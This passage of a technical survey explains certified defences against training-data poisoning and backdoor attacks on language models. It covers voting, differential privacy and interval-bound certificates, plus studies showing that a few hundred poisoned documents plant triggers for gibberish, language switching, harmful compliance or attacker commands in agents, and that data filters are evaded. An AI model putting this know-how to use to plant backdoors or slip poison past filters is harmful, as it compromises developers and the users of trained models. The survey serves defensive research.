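3. The average is about 0.07, so a lead of more than 14 percentage points is safe. Without the noise it had to be 36.

If the attacker can move each image by 2 instead of 0.5, the average rises to 0.17 and the noise is almost useless. Rose and Oprea found the same pattern on MNIST, where their certified radius was substantially larger than plain bagging's when each image could move by 1, but nearly the same when it could move by 2.

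Triggers are much harder to certify, because every model receives the altered test input, even if its training sample is clean. A trigger of size 0.5 raises the average in the example from 0.07 to 0.41, so certification would require a lead of 82 points. Rose and Oprea also use finer distances than total variation, which can certify smaller leads.

Rose and Oprea's experiments show that sampling helps against backdoors. An earlier method, RAB, adds noise to the whole training set without sampling. On images of 1s and 7s, RAB certifies nothing once the attacker has altered more than 0.5% of the training images. Rose and Oprea's method retains over 45% certified accuracy at 2%, when each altered training image and the test input move by at most 1. At 2%, about 260 images move, so the total distance is up to √260 ≈ 16. RAB's noise has to grow in proportion to that distance, and because pixels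 range only from 0 to 1, it would obscure the images. With sampling, each model's training sample contains only a few altered images, so moderate noise is enough.

Label noise improved on plain bagging only for two-class problems. In distinguishing 1s from 7s, heavy noise on both features and labels gave certificates against poisoning of up to 3.5% of the training set. An image remains usable under some noise because it has hundreds of pixels, but each example has only one label, so label noise destroys much more information.

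### A guarantee from differential privacy

Differential privacy was invented to protect the people whose data a model trains on. A randomised training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one point barely changes the probability of any result. Defenders against poisoning want the same property. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses differential privacy to certify agents that learn from a fixed record of past decisions. The paper relies on the guarantee extending to anything computed from the trained model, including its predictions.

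In its strict form, the definition says that one change can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^a. (The privacy literature writes ε for a, but ε is the poison fraction here.) Applying the definition k times, once for each change, gives

P(other class after k changes) ≤ e^(ka) × P(other class before).

Suppose a = 0.1 and the trained model labels a certain e-mail "spam" in 90% of training runs. The probability of another label starts at 10%. After five changes it is at most 16.5%, after ten at most 27.2%, and after 16 at most 49.5%. "Spam" is still the majority label, so the certificate covers 16 changes. The bound passes 50% at the seventeenth change and 100% at the twenty-fourth, where it no longer limits the probability.

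The guarantee therefore weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned points. With a = 1, one change can raise the 10% to 27% and two can raise it to 74%, so the certificate covers only one change. A smaller a strengthens the guarantee considerably but requires more randomness in training, which usually lowers accuracy.

Averaging the inequality over test inputs also bounds the expected test error, without requiring convexity or concentration. If the clean error is 1% and ka = 1, the error after poisoning is at most 2.7%, averaged over the randomness of training. This guarantee is more like the 2017 certificate than any that voting provides, but the error from a single training run can still exceed the bound.

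The usual way to train neural networks privately is DP-SGD, a form of gradient descent that limits each example's influence on a step and adds noise to the result. Its guarantee allows a small additive term δ as well as the factor e^a. Over k changes, these terms add up to δ(1 + e^a + … + e^((k−1)a)), which also grows exponentially in k.

Multiplying worst cases in this way makes the bound looser than necessary. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead uses the full privacy profile, the curve that gives the necessary δ for every a. It reports higher certified accuracy for DP-SGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than earlier analyses, one of which it had to correct before the comparison.

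### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

In partition voting, each model needs enough data to learn the task. If n clean points are enough, a training set of N points can train N/n models. When those models favour the right answer by a fixed fraction of the votes, the certified radius is a fixed fraction of N/n. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suggest that no defence can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

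Take one test input, and let n be the smallest number of clean points from which at least one plausible learner gets that input right with some fixed probability. (A plausible learner is one that learns from the data, unlike one that always answers "spam".) The attacker knows the source of the data and can insert and remove points. The conjecture is that such an attacker can reduce every plausible learner's chance of a correct answer to that of a random guess, using a number of changes that is on average at most proportional to N/n.

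Wang and colleagues prove matching rates for two simple tasks. In one, labels for different inputs are unrelated, so a learner can only memorise them. For example, if there are 1,000 equally common newsletters, each either spam or legitimate, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 e-mails before it is likely to have seen a particular one. A training set of 100,000 e-mails contains about 100 copies of that newsletter. If an attacker adds 100 copies with the opposite label, the defender cannot tell which label is correct. The lethal dose is therefore about 100,000/1,000 = 100.

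In the other task, the easiest possible one, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match C groups with C class names. Here n is proportional to C, and the lethal dose to N/C.

They also argue more generally that if two possible sources of data differ by a total variation distance of t, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/t points to tell them apart. An attacker can make data from one source look like data from the other by changing, on average, tN of the N training points. These two numbers are inversely related, as the conjecture predicts, but 1/t is only a minimum for the number of points the learner needs. If the number it needs, n, is far larger than 1/t, the argument no longer supports a limit of N/n poisoned points.

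This weakness affects their third case, where each class follows a bell curve. For this case they prove that n is *at least* proportional to C/Δ and that the attack succeeds by changing a share of the data proportional to Δ/C. Δ is small when the test input is almost equally close to two class centres. But estimating a centre to within 0.01 standard deviations takes about 10,000 points, not 100. Ignoring constant factors, the conjecture would then put the lethal dose at 0.01% of the data. With a single feature and plenty of data, a learner that compares class medians should withstand closer to 1%. This objection is an inference from their lemmas, not a published refutation, although Suya and colleagues name only the first two tasks as rigorously proven.

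No one has proved the upper limit for realistic tasks such as CIFAR-10. Even if it holds, another defence could tolerate ten times as much poison as one that is "optimal up to a constant factor". Suya and colleagues note that the conjecture concerns targeted attacks and may overestimate indiscriminate ones, because the poison that changes one test prediction may not affect another.

The conjecture has nevertheless led to better defences by drawing attention to how much data a learner needs. Wang and colleagues trained DPA's models on automatically varied copies of their images. On CIFAR-10, the models reached the same accuracy with half the data, so the defender could split the training set into twice as many parts. This roughly doubled the attack size that DPA tolerated, and on GTSRB the tolerated size more than tripled.

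They also tested the idea in reverse. A nearest-neighbour defence had certified far larger attacks than DPA at low accuracy, which suggested that its underlying learner needed less data. When they gave DPA's models the same hand-designed image features and a similar nearest-neighbour rule, DPA became about as robust as that defence.

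## Bounding every possible training run

Voting limits the influence of a poisoned point, but it requires many models, each trained on a small part of the data. A defender can instead train a single model in the usual way and compute bounds on the parameters that training could have produced. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) call their version Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*.

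Abstract Gradient Training (AGT) keeps a lower and an upper limit for every model parameter. Both start at the parameter's initial value. At each step of gradient descent, AGT widens the interval between them to contain the result of that step for every poisoned dataset within the attacker's budget. The final intervals contain every model that the attacker could have produced, so any property shared by all the models in them holds whatever the attacker did. The intervals usually also contain many models that no attack can produce, which makes the method sound but incomplete.

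The proof works through the training steps one at a time, so it doesn't require a convex loss and holds whether training ends at a global minimum, a local minimum or neither.

### One weight, step by step

In a small example, a model with one weight θ predicts θx and has the squared loss (θx − y)². All ten training points have x = 1 and y = 1, and the attacker may change one label to any value between −1 and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, and each step subtracts 0.25 times the average gradient over all ten points. The gradient at a point is 2x(θx − y), which equals 2(θ − y) because x = 1.

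1. At θ = 0, a clean point has a gradient of −2, and a point with the label −1 has a gradient of 2. The average is therefore between −2 (no poison) and (9 × (−2) + 2)/10 = −1.6.
2. The first step takes θ to somewhere between 0.4 and 0.5. So far the interval is exact.
3. In the second step, θ may be anywhere in that interval. A clean gradient is then between −1.2 and −1, and a poisoned one can be as high as 3. The average is between −1.2 and (9 × (−1) + 3)/10 = −0.6.
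4. AGT gets the new lower limit from the lowest weight and the highest gradient: 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.55. It gets the upper limit from the highest weight and the lowest gradient: 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.8.

The attacker can only bring θ to between 0.6 and 0.75. The calculated interval is wider than this because step 4 combines values that never occur together. A gradient of −0.6 requires a weight of 0.5, but the calculation pairs it with a weight of 0.4. This error grows quickly.

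| Steps | Weights an attacker can cause | AGT's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 to 0.75 | 0.55 to 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.70 to 0.88 | 0.55 to 1.03 |
| 6 | 0.79 to 0.98 | −0.15 to 1.93 |
| 10 | 0.80 to 1.00 | −4.77 to 6.57 |

After six steps, AGT can no longer certify that the model gives x = 1 a positive score, although no attack comes close to making it negative. Gradient descent pulls all the possible runs towards similar weights, but the interval calculation does not capture this effect, and each step multiplies the interval's width by 1.5 and adds 0.1. The loss in this example is convex, so local minima do not cause the looseness.

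With 1,000 points instead of ten, one changed label adds only 0.001 to the width per step, so the width after ten steps is 0.11 instead of 11.3. But each step still multiplies the existing width by 1.5. Sosnin and colleagues report that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer epochs than usual.

### Many parameters and arbitrary points

For a neural network, AGT applies the same interval arithmetic to every number in the calculation. If a weight is between 0.4 and 0.5 and its input is between 1 and 2, their product is between 0.4 and 1. AGT carries these intervals forward through the layers to the output and then backward to the gradients. A second technique, which extends the CROWN algorithm, bounds the output with linear functions instead of constants. Its bounds tend to be tighter for deep networks but can be looser for small ones, so Sosnin and colleagues compute both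 sets and keep the tighter bounds.

For each parameter, AGT finds the n points whose alteration would change the gradient most. These points usually differ between parameters, but the intervals allow for all the worst cases at once, as if an attacker who can flip only one label could flip a different one for each parameter. This makes the bounds looser, and they also tend to weaken exponentially with network depth.

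An attacker who may insert any point can defeat this calculation, because a point with x = 1,000 and y = −1,000 has a gradient of 2 million at θ = 0. The defender therefore has to *clip* the gradients, which means limiting each entry of each point's gradient to between −κ and κ. In the example with κ = 2, the attacker can replace one of the ten points with anything, and the first step still leaves θ between 0.4 and 0.5. The certificate applies only to training that uses this clipping, so the defender has to change the training algorithm. A small κ also slows learning from clean points.

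To certify a prediction, the defender runs the test input through the network with the final intervals as weights. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within the budget can change the prediction. For backdoor attacks, the defender also replaces the test input with an interval wide enough to contain the trigger.

### Energy use, retinal scans and steering

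The 2024 experiments cover four tasks. The largest dataset has about 2 million records of household electricity use. A network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons was trained on it for one epoch, or 205 steps in batches of 10,000. AGT gave useful bounds on the squared error even when the attacker could alter every record by a limited amount. The bounds were looser for wider and deeper networks.

The medical task is to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones. Sosnin and colleagues first trained a small convolutional network without the rarest condition, drusen, and then fine-tuned its dense layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them showing drusen. Only the drusen scans could be poisoned. If the attacker could change only labels, the certified accuracy stayed above the original network's until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong, or 20% of the drusen scans. Below that limit,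 fine-tuning is certain to improve accuracy on the test scans. If the attacker could instead change each pixel by 0.02, the limit was about 500 scans.

The result for backdoors was much weaker. Even with no poison in the training data, a change of 0.009 per pixel in the test image brought certified accuracy below 50%, which is no better than guessing.

In the driving task, a network predicts the steering angle from a camera image. Sosnin and colleagues trained it on five videos, then fine-tuned its dense layers on a sixth with difficult lighting. The attacker could slightly falsify the angles recorded for the sixth video. Fine-tuning reduced the error on that video, but the certified limit on the error rose with the number of falsified angles and especially with the size of each change. As with a linear layer on frozen features, the certificates for both fine-tuned networks assume that the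 earlier training data were clean.

AGT can be compared directly with other certificates on MNIST, where the attacker flips labels and the network receives 32 features computed from each image. AGT certified more than Rosenfeld and colleagues' randomised smoothing only when there were few flips, and it never did better than partition voting with 3,000 models. The training run was also unusually short, with only three gradient steps, because each batch contained all 60,000 images and training lasted three epochs.

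AGT's main advantage is speed. The 3,000 voting models took about 20 hours to train, while AGT took a few seconds. Sosnin and colleagues say that AGT typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, but their own timings range from 1.3 times as long for the driving network to almost ten times as long for the retinal scans.

### What has to stay fixed

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, extend the method into a single framework for altered, removed and replaced training data. They state three assumptions:

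- Training starts from the same initial parameters with and without the attack.
- It processes the points in the same order, with each replacement in the place of the point it replaces.
- The attacker cannot influence settings such as the learning rate or the number of steps.

A certificate applies to one random seed. This is enough for a model that is already trained, because the defender wants to know what the same run would have produced on clean data. The certificate does not cover a later run with a new seed, or a run whose learning rate the defender chose using poisoned data.

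The certificate also does not automatically cover an attacker who inserts points, as in the 2017 game. Most training code shuffles the data, and adding one point can change the whole shuffle. Levine and Feizi's hash avoids this problem. Sosnin and colleagues note that they could relax their assumptions, but this would take more computation and loosen the bounds.

AGT also defines the budget n unusually, as the number of altered points allowed in every batch. With n = 100 and the 205 batches of the electricity data, the certificate covers up to 20,500 altered records if they are spread evenly across the batches. If the attacker can put them all in one batch, it covers only 100. A defender who keeps the order of the records secret could use a probabilistic guarantee between these two numbers.

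The same intervals have uses outside poisoning. If a user asks a company to delete their data, the company can keep serving predictions that are certified not to change when that data is removed. The previous section used differential privacy to prove robustness to poisoning, but the intervals can also be used in reverse, to help with privacy. A prediction that is stable under many replacements reveals little about any one person, so the defender can add less noise before releasing it. In tests by Sosnin and colleagues, predictions stayed nearly as accurate as noise-free ones at privacy budgets up to ten times stricter than was possible with the standard amount of noise.

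### Where the looseness comes from

The 2025 framework also replaces interval arithmetic with optimisation. A solver can search for the smallest and largest value each parameter can reach under constraints that describe the training steps. Sosnin and colleagues compared these methods on Halfmoons, a synthetic dataset whose two classes form interlocking crescents. They used 128 training points, a support vector machine with ten parameters, 14 training steps and a budget of one label flip. The table gives the total width of the ten final intervals.

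| Method | Steps handled together | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Linear approximation | 14 | 207.7 | 3 minutes |
| Exact constraints | 1 | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact constraints | 5 | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact constraints | 14 | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Solving each step exactly removes less than half of the width. Most of the looseness comes from reducing the possible models to separate intervals after every step, which discards the connections between parameters and the record of which label the attacker flipped. The bounds therefore allow for an attacker who flips a different label at each step. The solver has to handle all 14 steps together to keep this information.

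With one label flip, training 128 more models is a much simpler way to get the exact answer. Sosnin and colleagues did this as a check, and every limit from the full exact calculation matched a model that some label flip produces. A few predictions that no flip can change still remained uncertified, because the separate intervals allow combinations of parameters that no single flip produces.

### Data, training and test in one problem

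The exact method of 2026 removes this last source of looseness by including the test predictions in the same optimisation problem. Sosnin and colleagues build it from three groups of constraints:

1. *Data.* Each training point has a yes-or-no variable for whether the attacker alters it, and at most n of these can be "yes". An altered point may take any value that the budget allows, while the others keep their original values.
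2. *Training.* The problem contains every intermediate number of the training run, including the parameters after each step. More yes-or-no variables record whether each neuron is active and whether each point has a positive hinge loss. Some constraints multiply two unknowns, such as a weight and an altered feature, which makes the problem quadratic.
3. *Test.* Each test input has a yes-or-no variable for its predicted class. The solver maximises the number of wrong predictions.

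Such a problem is called a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. The solver searches region by region, as in Costa and colleagues' work on logistic regression, tracking the best attack found so far and an upper limit on what any attack can achieve. When the two are equal, the answer is exact, and the certificate is sound and complete. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

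In principle, this proof covers ordinary networks with hidden layers, because it doesn't require a convex loss or the infinitely wide layers that the neural tangent kernel certificates rely on. However, the network's loss must be written exactly in this form, which is possible for the hinge loss and squared error but not for the more common cross-entropy loss.

The experiments are much more limited. Every model is a single linear layer with hinge loss or squared error, so the losses are convex, as they were for the 2017 bound. The certificate describes the model after a fixed number of training steps, whereas the 2017 bound assumes that training reaches the minimum. The datasets have between 80 and 320 training points, and the solver had one hour and eight processor threads for each problem.

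On a version of Halfmoons with 100 training points, the solver proved that it had found the worst attack only for budgets below six label flips. There are about 75 million ways to flip five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to flip six. For up to about four flips, the program's search for attacks can find the worst one by retraining on every combination, so the rest of the method adds little to brute force on this dataset. The rest of the method matters more when the attacker can choose new feature values, because no one can list all the possibilities. On Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, Sosnin and colleagues allowed the attacker to replace eight of the 80 training points with arbitrary ones.

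In all these settings, the earlier interval methods gave a certified accuracy of 0%. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets. One label in 100 has a much larger effect on the average gradient than one in a batch of 10,000, as in the one-weight example. The exact method works on small datasets, where the interval method is useless, but its optimisation problem soon becomes too large to solve. The number of yes-or-no variables grows with the product of layers, neurons per layer, batch size and steps. A network with two layers of 100 neurons, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 100, would need about 20 million variables. The defender can therefore get a sound bound without convexity, but more steps, more parameters or a larger budget will make it looser or harder to compute.

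Sosnin and colleagues present the exact method as a proof of concept. They argue that it is useful at this scale because it can show what the worst possible poison looks like and where the faster methods lose precision, which may lead to better attacks and certificates. For example, they searched for the most disruptive attack on a linear model that predicts diabetes progression, when the attacker can change 50 of 320 target values by up to 0.5. The optimal attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling. Analysing only the minimum of the loss would not reveal this effect.

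## Language models: small absolute budgets, rare triggers and generated text

The exact certificates for training runs cover at most a linear model trained on a few hundred data points. A large language model trains on hundreds of billions of tokens, and much of that text comes from web pages that strangers can edit. At this scale, the best evidence about the budget an attacker needs comes from attack experiments.

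### 250 documents, whatever the size

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of documents. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, following the common "Chinchilla-optimal" rule for balancing model size against data. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model size and dataset size, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and used three random seeds for each number.

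The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so it is very high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

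With 250 poisoned documents (0.00016% of the largest model's tokens), the increase at the end of training exceeded 200 for every combination of model and dataset. The attack failed with 100 documents. The backdoor also appeared after the model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents in every run.

The experiments used only three document counts, so the threshold could have risen from just over 100 for the smallest model to almost 250 for the largest without changing these results. The similar learning curves make a much larger increase unlikely.

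In another experiment, Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia, a family of open models with published mid-training checkpoints, so that it would switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied the share of poison between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned samples. They also poisoned three checkpoints already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. With the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, all three learned the behaviour after about four fully poisoned batches.

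Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present, and the number of poisoned examples it needed hardly changed when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the switch to German at all three dataset sizes tested. According to a formula fitted to those runs, a hundredfold larger dataset requires only about 17% more poisoned examples for an 80% success rate. Other formulas would also fit the data, so the 17% figure is rough.

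### Why more clean text does not dilute the poison

In the newsletter example, the attacker has to match the number of clean copies, which grows with the dataset. A rare trigger has no clean copies to match, and the developer can't show the model what to do after the trigger by adding more clean text that doesn't contain it.

The way language models train probably contributes too. The 2017 defender minimises an average loss, so a single poisoned point counts for less as the dataset grows. A language model typically trains on most documents only once or a few times, and the size of the update from one document depends on the learning rate and the batch, not on the size of the dataset. Later clean text can weaken the backdoor only if its updates happen to undo that change. This explanation is an inference, but it fits another result from the GPT-3.5 experiments. When Souly and colleagues reduced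 the learning rate by a factor of 16, the number of examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

They suggest a further reason, which is that larger models learn from fewer examples. That could cancel out whatever dilution the extra text causes.

Training on clean data undoes some of the poison's effect. The switch to German slowly became less reliable over at least 1,700 further steps of training on clean text. In fine-tuning, when all the poison came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success to nearly zero. The same amount of clean data had little effect when the poison was spread through it, presumably because training kept including new poisoned examples until the end.

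Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. After Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 German questions with English answers, the attack's success rate fell below 30%. Similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. The defender in this test needed to know that the attacker wanted German answers, but not what the trigger was.

### The number depends on the behaviour

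"Near-constant" means that the number hardly changes with the size of the dataset. It can still differ greatly between behaviours, models and training settings.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, in which the planted behaviour was a hidden call to an external tool. As in the earlier study, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training set. But no backdoor succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the training set, and success became common only from about 1,000. That is more than ten times the number needed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold in these runs, compared with a hundredfold in those of Souly and colleagues, so they are a weaker test of whether the required number stays constant.

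The clean examples instead kept the behaviour hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models showed the behaviour on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, checking whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives a developer's later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer's command line. The backdoor was meant to make the agents run a command of the attacker's choice. Each model had 32 attempts at every prompt, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt ran the command.

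With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack on the largest model succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of text that occurs naturally in some users' requests, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string that the attacker had to place in the agent's input. With the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005% of the data), the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts in a run with one seed. That model never ran the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

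A backdoor planted with ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiments rarely worked. The two studies differ in the behaviour, the later training and the definition of success, and it isn't clear which difference matters most. Hu and colleagues also trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results do not show whether the number of documents required would grow with the dataset.

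They found that larger models kept the backdoor better. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* found the opposite for a milder behaviour, a preference for one company over its competitor. Before fine-tuning, the poison clearly shifted preferences at every model size, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After instruction tuning on clean data, the smallest model retained about 40% of the shift and the two largest less than 15%. There is therefore support both for the belief that post-training cleans up a model and for the belief that scale makes backdoors permanent, depending on what the attacker planted.

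### The convex bound applied to a language model

If a language model met every premise of the 2017 proof, the bound would be the clean model's loss plus ε times the highest loss any permitted poison can have.

For the model with 13 billion parameters, 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens, so ε is about 0.0000016. If a tenth of each prediction goes to uniform guessing over 50,000 tokens, as in the compression bounds, no token can have a loss above 19 bits. The poison term is then

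0.0000016 × 19 ≈ 0.00003 bits per token.

If the clean model has a loss of 3 bits per token, the certificate guarantees a loss of at most 3.00003 bits. This holds even without a filter, because the loss on any text is at most 19 bits per token. To raise the average loss by 0.1 bits, an attacker would need at least 0.5% of the data, or about 800,000 documents of the same length.

The certificate would be correct, and the backdoor would work anyway, because ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger.

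Benchmarks can also miss a backdoor. Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored Pythia model with the original on eight standard tests. The scores differed by at most one percentage point, and the backdoored model sometimes scored higher.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* studies how average quality falls as the poison fraction ε grows. In its training runs, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text is roughly Cε^a, where C and a depend on the size of the model and the length of training. If the loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum, a should be 2, because the poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to ε and the loss near the minimum rises with the square of that distance. The measured exponents are not whole numbers. The paper's explanation is that rare examples carry much of the information in real data, which breaks the smoothness assumption.

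Under any such law, the damage disappears as ε approaches zero. The paper used larger poison fractions than backdoor studies do, so using its results to predict the damage at 0.00016% would be extrapolation. It also did not measure backdoors, and a smooth curve for average quality cannot reveal a change in some other behaviour between 100 and 250 documents.

### What a feasible set could be for text

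The filter did not matter for the average loss, but stopping backdoors requires one that keeps the harmful documents out. The 2017 filters measured distance from a class mean, which has no obvious equivalent for documents. A filter could use the loss under a trained model, the distance between numerical representations of texts, a quality score, or the document's source. Researchers have tested versions of all but the last, with mostly poor results.

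*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) fine-tuned a model on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and discarded the half with the highest loss. This removed 48% of the poisoned examples, about as many as discarding a random half would. The poisoned examples trained the model to refuse, which was easier for the model to learn than normal answers. Koh and colleagues' loss filter had a similar weakness.

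*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. It tested three anomaly detectors for text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary training examples on the right subject.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines the output of tools that opponents of AI already use against web crawlers. One of these tools serves computer code with deliberate mistakes. Two thirds of its samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed a public filtering pipeline for code, compared with 95.0% of real code. For another kind of tool, a trivial change of format raised the pass rate from 16.4% to 91.9%. The filters checked the form of the content but not whether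 it was correct. Some of this material has already reached Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training.

Quality filters catch some poison. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an off-the-shelf classifier rated every poisoned document as low quality. But the experiment used undisguised poison, so the result is weak evidence that filters would stop an attacker who can run the same classifier before publishing.

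A filter's pass rate can also mislead on its own. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a standard pipeline discarded 94.5% of pages with a simulated poisoned comment, but it also discarded 92.8% of the same kind of pages with their natural comments. The pipeline removed most pages of this kind whether or not the comments were poisoned, and an attacker can compensate by posting more.

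If the attack needs only a few hundred documents, the filter has to catch nearly all of the poison. If 25,000 poisoned documents reach a developer's collection, a filter that catches 99% of them leaves 250. But the developer can tolerate many false alarms. At 1,680 tokens per document, 260 billion tokens are about 155 million documents, and losing 1% of them by mistake would hardly matter. It is harder to know which documents to discard, and a measured catch rate applies only to the kinds of poison that someone thought to test.

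A filter based on sources comes closest to the fixed filters of the 2017 proof. If a developer accepts text only from a list of sites, and the attacker cannot write to any of them, the attacker's budget is zero regardless of what the poison looks like. The guarantee depends on every listed site being closed to the attacker, and a shorter list provides less data. A milder option is to remove the parts of a page that strangers can write. Comment sections appeared on only 3.4% of the pages sampled in the study of comment poisoning, so a developer would lose little by dropping them. The same study found that attackers cannot use advertisements, because their text does not appear in the stored version of a page, so this route is closed without anyone having to recognise poison.

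### The cost of voting

Partition voting needs no feasible set, and it covers rare triggers as well as ordinary inputs. To withstand 250 insertions, the leading answer must be at least 501 votes ahead, so the defender needs at least 501 models even if they all agree. The table shows how many tokens and parameters each model gets if the defender divides 260 billion tokens among them and uses 20 tokens per parameter.

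| Insertions to withstand | Lead as a share of the votes | Models | Tokens per model | Parameters per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | one model | 1 | 260 billion | 13 billion |
| 9 | 100% | 19 | 13.7 billion | 684 million |
| 250 | 100% | 501 | 519 million | 26 million |
| 250 | 40% | 1,253 | 208 million | 10 million |
| 2,500 | 100% | 5,001 | 52 million | 2.6 million |

The fourth row is more realistic than the third because a sentence can usually continue in several ways and the models will rarely all choose the same one.

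The 501 small models have 13 billion parameters in total, so running them all takes about as much compute as running the single large one. Training them takes about 1/500 of the compute, if training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. The obstacle is that each small model has only 26 million parameters, less than a twentieth of the smallest model that Souly and colleagues trained, and a vote among very weak language models does not produce a strong one. Giving each of the 501 models the full 13 billion parameters would require 130 trillion training tokens.

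The certificate is probably very pessimistic here because it assumes that a single poisoned document is enough to control a voter. If each voter needed about 250 poisoned documents, as larger models did, an attacker would need about 63,000 to control 251 of the 501 voters. Nobody has tested whether the figure of 250 holds for models this small, and a proof cannot rely on it. Calculating how much poison each voter can withstand, as Mohgaonkar and colleagues do for label flips, would make the certificate less pessimistic, but their calculation does not extend to language models of this kind.

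### Stability and validity

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) avoid the problem of weak voters by dividing only the post-training data. Every voter starts from the same pretrained model and learns from its own small part of a fine-tuning set. The voters choose each token of the reply by majority vote.

A certificate for one token holds only for attacks that leave every earlier token unchanged. Suppose an assistant writes "Pay 40 euros to Anna". The models vote on "40" with "Pay" already in place. If an attacker can change "Pay" to "Send", the models vote on how to continue a different sentence, and the lead that "40" had after "Pay" no longer applies.

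The remedy is to use the smallest radius among the tokens generated so far. If the first three tokens withstand 12, 5 and 9 changes, the three together withstand five. With at most five changes, the first token stays the same, so the vote on the second starts from the same text, and likewise for the third. The guarantee can weaken but cannot strengthen as the reply grows longer.

Ghitu and Wicker call this property *stability*, meaning that no token changes. It is stricter than most users need, since "Send 40 euros to Anna" would have been just as good. It is also hard to certify when the output could begin in several good ways, because these split the vote and leave the winner with a small lead. The alternative, *validity*, allows harmless changes of wording and requires only that the attacker cannot make the model produce an output from a list of harmful ones.

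Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA) certifies validity by finding the fewest votes an attacker must change to make a particular token win. At each step, the attacker takes a vote from the leading token and gives it to the target. Suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request, and the attacker wants that word to be "Sure".

| Changes | "I" | "Sorry" | "No" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
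| 0 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

"Sure" wins only after five changes, so the vote is valid against any four changes. The vote's stability is zero, because one change can put "Sorry" ahead of "I". TPA also improves on comparing the target only with the leader, because four changes could put "Sure" ahead of "I" but would still leave it behind "Sorry".

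For a harmful phrase, Ghitu and Wicker repeat the calculation at each position, assuming the model has already written the harmful tokens before it, and again take the smallest result. This is more cautious than necessary for a single exact phrase, because an attacker has to force every token in it, so the hardest token alone would give a valid limit. A bigger restriction is that the certificate covers only phrases on a list that someone has to write. It does not apply if the attacker gets the same dangerous advice into the reply in other words.

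Voting on every token is slow because all the models have to wait for the result before they continue. Voting on phrases of, say, five tokens is faster, but two models whose phrases differ in one word then count as disagreeing.

### Results for tool calls and preference tuning

The strongest results concern agents that choose between external tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a separate model with about a billion parameters on each part. They counted every valid tool call other than the chosen one as harmful. For the median test case, an attacker would have to add or remove at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the training set, to force a different call. This is almost the maximum guarantee possible with 500 models. If the attacker replaces examples instead, the guarantee is about half as large.

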